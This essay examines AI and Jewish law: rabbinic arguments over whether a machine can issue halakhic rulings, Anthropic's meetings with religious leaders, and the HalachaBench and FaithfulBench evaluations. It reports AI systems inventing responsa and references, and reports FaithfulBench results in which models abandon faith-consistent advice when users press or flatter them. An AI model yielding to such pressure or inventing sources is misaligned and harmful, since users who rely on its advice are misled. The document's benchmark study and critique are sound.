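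A developer cannot demand compliance for the same reasons as the high court. The elder belonged to the court's community, had argued his case before it, and could hope that a later court would agree with him. Nobody can yet reliably check an AI system's judgment, which gives the developer a simpler reason to want its system to comply. This reason will weaken if testing improves. It applies only to the system and gives the public no duty to defer to the developer.

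Some companies have begun to consult outsiders. Jewish Insider, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic held a two-day meeting for Christian leaders in March 2026. Several weeks later, in April, it held another with Confucian, Hindu, Jewish, Latter-day Saint, Sikh, Unitarian Universalist, African indigenous, Islamic and Taoist guests. Kalman, who attended the second meeting, wrote that he arrived skeptical and left hopeful. He would not say much about the meeting because the company had promised privacy.

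The meetings show whom Anthropic chose to consult, but they are not evidence that the guests gained any power over its decisions. Alex Pascal, a former adviser to President Biden on AI policy, told Jewish Insider that a few people are still designing AI and deploying it to everyone else. Privacy may have helped the guests speak freely, but it also prevents the public from learning what advice Anthropic rejected or why. The company could publish the proposals it rejected, with its reasons, without naming the guests, so that later critics could take up those proposals again.

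## Whether a machine can issue a legal ruling

Some rabbis have begun to ask whether a Jew with a question of law could rely on a machine's answer instead of a decisor's. Most of them say no, but for different reasons. Some point to the mistakes today's models make, which better models might avoid. Others raise objections that greater accuracy would not resolve. They believe that a decisor needs something no machine can have, or that a rabbi does more for people than answer their questions.

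### Four tasks

Rabbi Aharon Harel, who heads the Moriah Yeshiva in Israel, divides a decisor's work into four tasks, according to Israel National News. The table applies these tasks to the case of a cook who has spilled milk into a meat stew, which becomes forbidden if the milk flavors it.

| Task | The cook's question | Harel's view of using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying information | What do the codes say about milk in a meat stew? | Useful, if someone checks the sources in the books |
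| Choosing between opinions | Karo lets a gentile taste the stew to see whether the milk has flavored it, but Isserles reports a custom not to rely on this. Which should she follow? | Unacceptable |
| Applying the law | May she serve this stew tonight? | A starting point only |
| Making new law | Does the ban cover meat grown from cells in a laboratory? | A starting point only |

Harel uses AI almost every day. When he recently found no explicit discussion of a question in the *Shulḥan Arukh*, AI suggested a useful direction. He then studied the earlier authorities himself and consulted another rabbi.

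Rabbi Netanel Wiederblank, whose criticism of the Orthodox Union's study app was reported in Jewish Insider, takes the same view of the second task. Under a rule in the codes, reproduced in Sefaria's *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of The Rabbinate*, only a decision about an actual case counts as a ruling, so a student may say whose opinion he thinks the law follows. Harel and Wiederblank are therefore stricter with AI than the codes are with students. Their caution makes practical sense because a cook who asks a chatbot which opinion to follow will probably act on the answer within minutes.

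### Expertise without authority

Michael Abraham sees no objection in principle to rulings by AI. In *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings (Column 590)*, written within months of ChatGPT's release, he distinguishes formal authority from expertise. People had to obey the Sanhedrin because of its office. They don't have to obey a modern decisor, but they may rely on him because he knows the material and is probably right. Abraham argues that if a machine becomes equally likely to be right, they may rely on it too. He adds that a community's own rabbi does have formal authority, but only because the community gave it to him, as it could have given it to a cattle herder.

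In the comments, Abraham accepted that people could also rely on a learned gentile if they trusted him to tell the truth. A reader had objected that anyone who rules on Jewish law must be bound by the same commandments as the person who asks. That condition kept gentiles from separating tithes for a Jewish farmer, but an agent who separates tithes acts in the farmer's name, while an adviser only gives an opinion. Abraham's position is consistent, but far from the consensus. Tzohar's *Artificial Intelligence can Imitate Rabbinic Rulings* describes the opposite view, that only a qualified rabbi can rule, as the only one accepted across the rabbinic world today.

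Rabbi Yaakov Ariel, whom Abraham quotes, holds that only human thought can decide the law. Ariel cites Rabbi Menashe Klein, who preferred a Torah scroll checked by a person who made a mistake to one checked by a computer that did not. Abraham calls this absurd. He is right about scrolls, because whether a letter is missing is a plain fact. Ariel's view is more plausible for questions that depend on what people find reasonable, since there may be no separate fact for the computer to get right.

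A correspondent made a similar point in *Halakhic Ruling by AI*, citing "It is not in heaven" to argue that God gave the law to human beings and that their understanding decides it. Abraham answered that the machine imitates what a human would have ruled. That answer works for the milk in the stew, which rabbis have discussed for centuries. It is less convincing for a new invention on which no human has ruled, which is the kind of case the correspondent had asked about.

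Srugim's *תחומין כרך מ"ו* (2026), a review of the forty-sixth volume of *Techumin*, probably describes the two opposed articles that Harel discussed. Rabbi Yisrael Clark of Yeshivat Har Etzion considers and rejects the features said to set human rulings apart, and concludes that AI can rule. Rabbi Moshe Greenhut of the Mishpetei Eretz institute asks whether AI could serve as a judge or arbitrator. He concludes that it cannot replace a judge, mainly because a court receives its authority from the Torah, the public and God.

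Clark and Greenhut disagree less than it seems. Abraham distinguishes between decisors and judges. A cook who consults a decisor may ignore the advice, but the loser of a lawsuit has to pay what the judge orders. Clark could therefore be right about decisors and Greenhut about judges.

### Invented sources

For now, Harel's answer is "unequivocally not". AI has given him believable titles and references for responsa that do not exist, and he says he finds something fabricated almost every time he asks it a complex question.

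Kikar HaShabbat's *סכנה הלכתית ב-AI?* describes a system that Assaf Lechet built after chatbots gave him wrong answers. It retrieves passages only from the writings and lessons of Rabbi Yehoshua Inbal and tells the user when those sources do not cover the question. This should prevent most invented responsa. The system could still misread a passage or apply it to the wrong facts, so the article's claim of complete accuracy needs independent testing.

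The Israeli army's rabbinate has launched a chatbot called Ravbot. In Ynet's *We tested the IDF's new AI rabbi on Jewish law*, it avoided some of the most contentious questions. This may frustrate soldiers, but it leaves the choice between disputed opinions to a rabbi, as Harel would want.

### The ordination examinations

Abraham suggested giving AI the rabbinic ordination examinations and letting it rule if it passed. He expected it to do fairly well, because he thought the examinations did not test original thinking. The HalachaBench project has since tested seventeen models this way. Its sixty questions came from five exam papers set in the autumn of 2026, according to Kipa's *הבינה המלאכותית נבחנה במבחני הרבנות* (2026). They covered menstrual purity, marriage, ritual baths, agricultural commandments, and prayer and blessings. The models had no access to books or the internet, and each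 answered every question three times so that the project could check its consistency. The project's engineers said on a podcast that the models could not have memorized the answers, because the questions appeared after their training, according to a summary in NEWSru.co.il's *Авторы проекта HalachaBench рассказали о том, как ИИ проходил экзамен на раввина* (2026).

Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 79.7 points out of 100, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 73.3. Grok scored only about 22 or 23.

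The grading is the weakest part of the project. The examinations have no official answer key, so Fable 5.1, the eventual winner, wrote the marking scheme, and Astra, the runner-up, graded the answers. The engineers told the podcast that they compared the judgments of different systems to guard against bias. They also checked some 2,000 citations in the scheme against Sefaria's library. This would catch an invented source, but not an important opinion that the scheme left out. If Fable omitted the same opinion from both the scheme and its own answers, it would lose no marks. No rabbi reviewed the scheme or the answers. Abraham had wanted decisors to evaluate a machine's rulings, and even a small sample graded by rabbis who did not know which model had written each answer would make the scores more credible.

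The best model's score of 79.7 means that it missed about a fifth of what the scheme required for full answers, not that four out of five of its rulings were right. The missing part may be the exception that decides a case. An older OpenAI model beat a newer one because it wrote fuller answers, and the engineers suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer one to be brief.

The models did best on prayer and tithes, where the rules are more formal, and worst on family purity and marital intimacy. This is unfortunate because people may be most tempted to ask a chatbot the questions they are embarrassed to ask a rabbi.

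Rabbi Avraham Stav called the results fascinating but wanted to know how the models would do with access to books and the internet. He joked that, unlike human rabbis, they do not need to answer him on the Sabbath. An open-book test would be closer to how people use AI, and the scores might well be higher. But the test would still give the models all the facts, and a real cook may not know which facts matter.

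The Rabbinate does not treat passing its examinations as sufficient for certification either. Three women sat them in April 2026 after a Supreme Court ruling, but passing will not make them rabbis, according to Religion News Service's *Despite obstructions, Israeli women sit for rabbinate exams in a historic first* (2026). The Israel Democracy Institute says the examinations are one of several conditions for certification and that most people who take them are never ordained. A high score is therefore evidence of knowledge, which is all Abraham requires, but it does not confer the office that Tzohar requires.

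### Advice under pressure

*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, including Kalman, 2026) tests whether models give religious people advice that fits their faith. The Judaism part has 48 scenarios in which someone describes a personal decision and asks for help. The standard for the advice comes from *Mesillat Yesharim*, an eighteenth-century ethical guide by Moshe Ḥayyim Luzzatto, and reviewers with knowledge of Judaism audited the scenarios.

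Five models answered each scenario with no information about the user's religion, with a single line identifying the user as a practicing believer, and with a guide based on the tradition's sources. The user then pushed back once, in one of six ways, such as flattery or insistence. This produced 4,320 conversations about Judaism. Two AI judges scored the advice before and after the pushback, from −1 if it went against the user's tradition to +1 if a wise member of that tradition would endorse it.

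Across all the traditions tested, naming the user's faith improved the first answer but did not stop models from yielding when the user pressed them. The guide helped with both. In one Catholic scenario, GPT-5.6 Terra first rejected assisted death for the user's dying father and scored +1, but its advice scored −1 after the user asked it to set the faith aside. A rabbi should change his ruling if he learns a new fact, but not because the questioner dislikes the answer.

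This is relevant to applying principles to a person's life, but it does not test halakhic rulings. *Mesillat Yesharim* is about piety and self-discipline, and the cook could not use it to decide whether to serve her stew. One round of pressure also shows little about advice given over months or years. As in HalachaBench, a model that took the test also helped grade it, though here each score was the average of two judges.

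### Fear and responsibility

Harel does not expect accuracy to settle whether a machine can issue a ruling because, he says, "even when AI no longer lies, it will not have reverence for Heaven". He is afraid of giving a wrong answer when people bring him questions, and he believes this fear is part of the work, along with humility and divine help. Rabbi Yuval Cherlow, who condemned the invented AI rabbi, likewise writes that a ruling requires personal responsibility and "fear of ruling", according to NEWSru.co.il.

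Fear may matter because it makes a rabbi check his sources, ask a colleague or admit that he does not know, though it can also make him needlessly strict. Developers can train a model to take the same precautions and test whether it does, so this part of the objection concerns reliability. But if Harel values fear as part of serving God, no test result could change his mind. Abraham's position implies that the cook needs a correct answer, whether or not her adviser feels fear.

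Responsibility is harder to dismiss, because it is more than a feeling. Under the Mishnah's law of mistaken rulings, an ordinary person who relied on the high court did not have to bring an offering, but the court's error could require one. The rule never covered individual rabbis, but it shows how responsibility can move from the person who asks to the people who rule. A chatbot cannot take on that responsibility, so it stays with the user unless a rabbi or a company accepts it. This is a good reason to have a named rabbi approve rulings that people will act on, but it does not show that a machine cannot work out the answer. A rabbi who approved answers without examining them would also be little more than the conduit that Harel fears.

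### Knowing the person who asks

Rabbi Chaim Hillel Raskin writes in *AI Paskening Halacha* that a decisor must know the sources, the details of the question and how the law applies to the person asking. The answer can depend on whether the person asks before or after the event, whether the need is pressing, and how observant the person is. Raskin thinks AI has limited ability to judge the last of these. A chatbot could ask about most of them, such as whether a cook has guests on the way and nothing else to serve. It may miss what she leaves out, but a rabbi answering a stranger's text message may miss it too.

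Abraham rejects the idea that a decisor should fit the ruling to the person. He thinks an expert should set out the legal options and the drawbacks of each, and the questioner should choose. A machine could present the options in this way.

Cherlow's counterexample is Rabbi Moshe Feinstein's decision to let a blind man bring his guide dog into a synagogue. Cherlow believes Feinstein knew from the start that he had to permit it for human reasons, and only then looked for the legal arguments. Abraham would have a machine list the arguments on both sides and let the blind man decide. But the man also needs the congregation to accept his dog, and they may not accept it because he chose an option from a list, whereas a ruling from a rabbi they respect can persuade them.

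Tzohar, whose ethics center Cherlow heads, concedes that AI might learn from past responsa how emotion affects rulings, and that some human authorities hardly consider emotion. Its main argument is that people who consult a rabbi want a connection with another person as well as an answer. In Exodus, Moses tells his father-in-law, Jethro, that the people come to him "to seek God". Abraham replies to Tzohar that wanting such a connection gives some people a reason to visit a rabbi but does not justify forbidding others to ask a machine.

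Abraham has the stronger legal argument in this exchange, and Tzohar's article itself ends by partly hoping and partly predicting that God-fearing people will not turn to AI. It also cites Rabbi Abraham Isaac Kook's view that a ruling has no effect unless the public accepts it. That view could eventually support AI rulings, since most of the Haredim in Ruth Tsuria's informal poll had already asked AI halakhic questions.

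### Toil as the commandment

According to The Nation, the Haredi leaders who met in Lakewood in January 2026 argued that interpreting the Torah is a communal activity that requires *ameilut*, or toil. This objection would apply even to a machine that never made mistakes. Rashi found the duty to toil in Leviticus, where he read "If you walk in My statutes" as a call to toil in Torah. If the effort is itself the commandment, a machine cannot study for a Jew, just as it cannot wear tefillin for him. Better models would make the problem worse by giving students more reason to skip the work.

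According to Israel National News, the immediate cause of the meeting was that rabbis had discovered AI services that anyone could reach by dialing a number, even from a phone without internet access. In Israel, a rabbinic committee blocks such numbers on kosher phones, but American communities have no equivalent. The rabbis also warned of addiction and dependency.

The argument from toil is persuasive about study, but it does not rule out asking a machine for a ruling. A cook who calls her rabbi also avoids the toil of working out the answer. The argument applies more directly to the rabbi. If he routinely lets AI do his research, he may lose the skill to recognize an invented responsum.

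Earlier inventions also changed the skills that study required. Rabbi Ido Rechnitz points out that scholars needed excellent memories until the rabbis wrote down the oral law, and that printing and the searchable databases sold since 1990 changed the required skills again. Those tools mainly saved people from copying, memorizing and searching, but AI can also produce the argument. Abraham agrees with the Lakewood rabbis that the value of study lies in doing it oneself. He does not think AI threatens that value, because geniuses have never made other people's learning pointless.

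Haredi critics of the ban pointed to kosher uses for AI. Some users of Imamother, a forum for Orthodox women, say that AI motivates them to see a doctor or dentist. One, who worried that she was disobeying the rabbis, could not believe that God would "rather I be completely dysfunctional than use this tool". The argument from toil would rule out having AI write a student's analysis of a page of Talmud, but it gives these women no reason to stop using AI in these ways.
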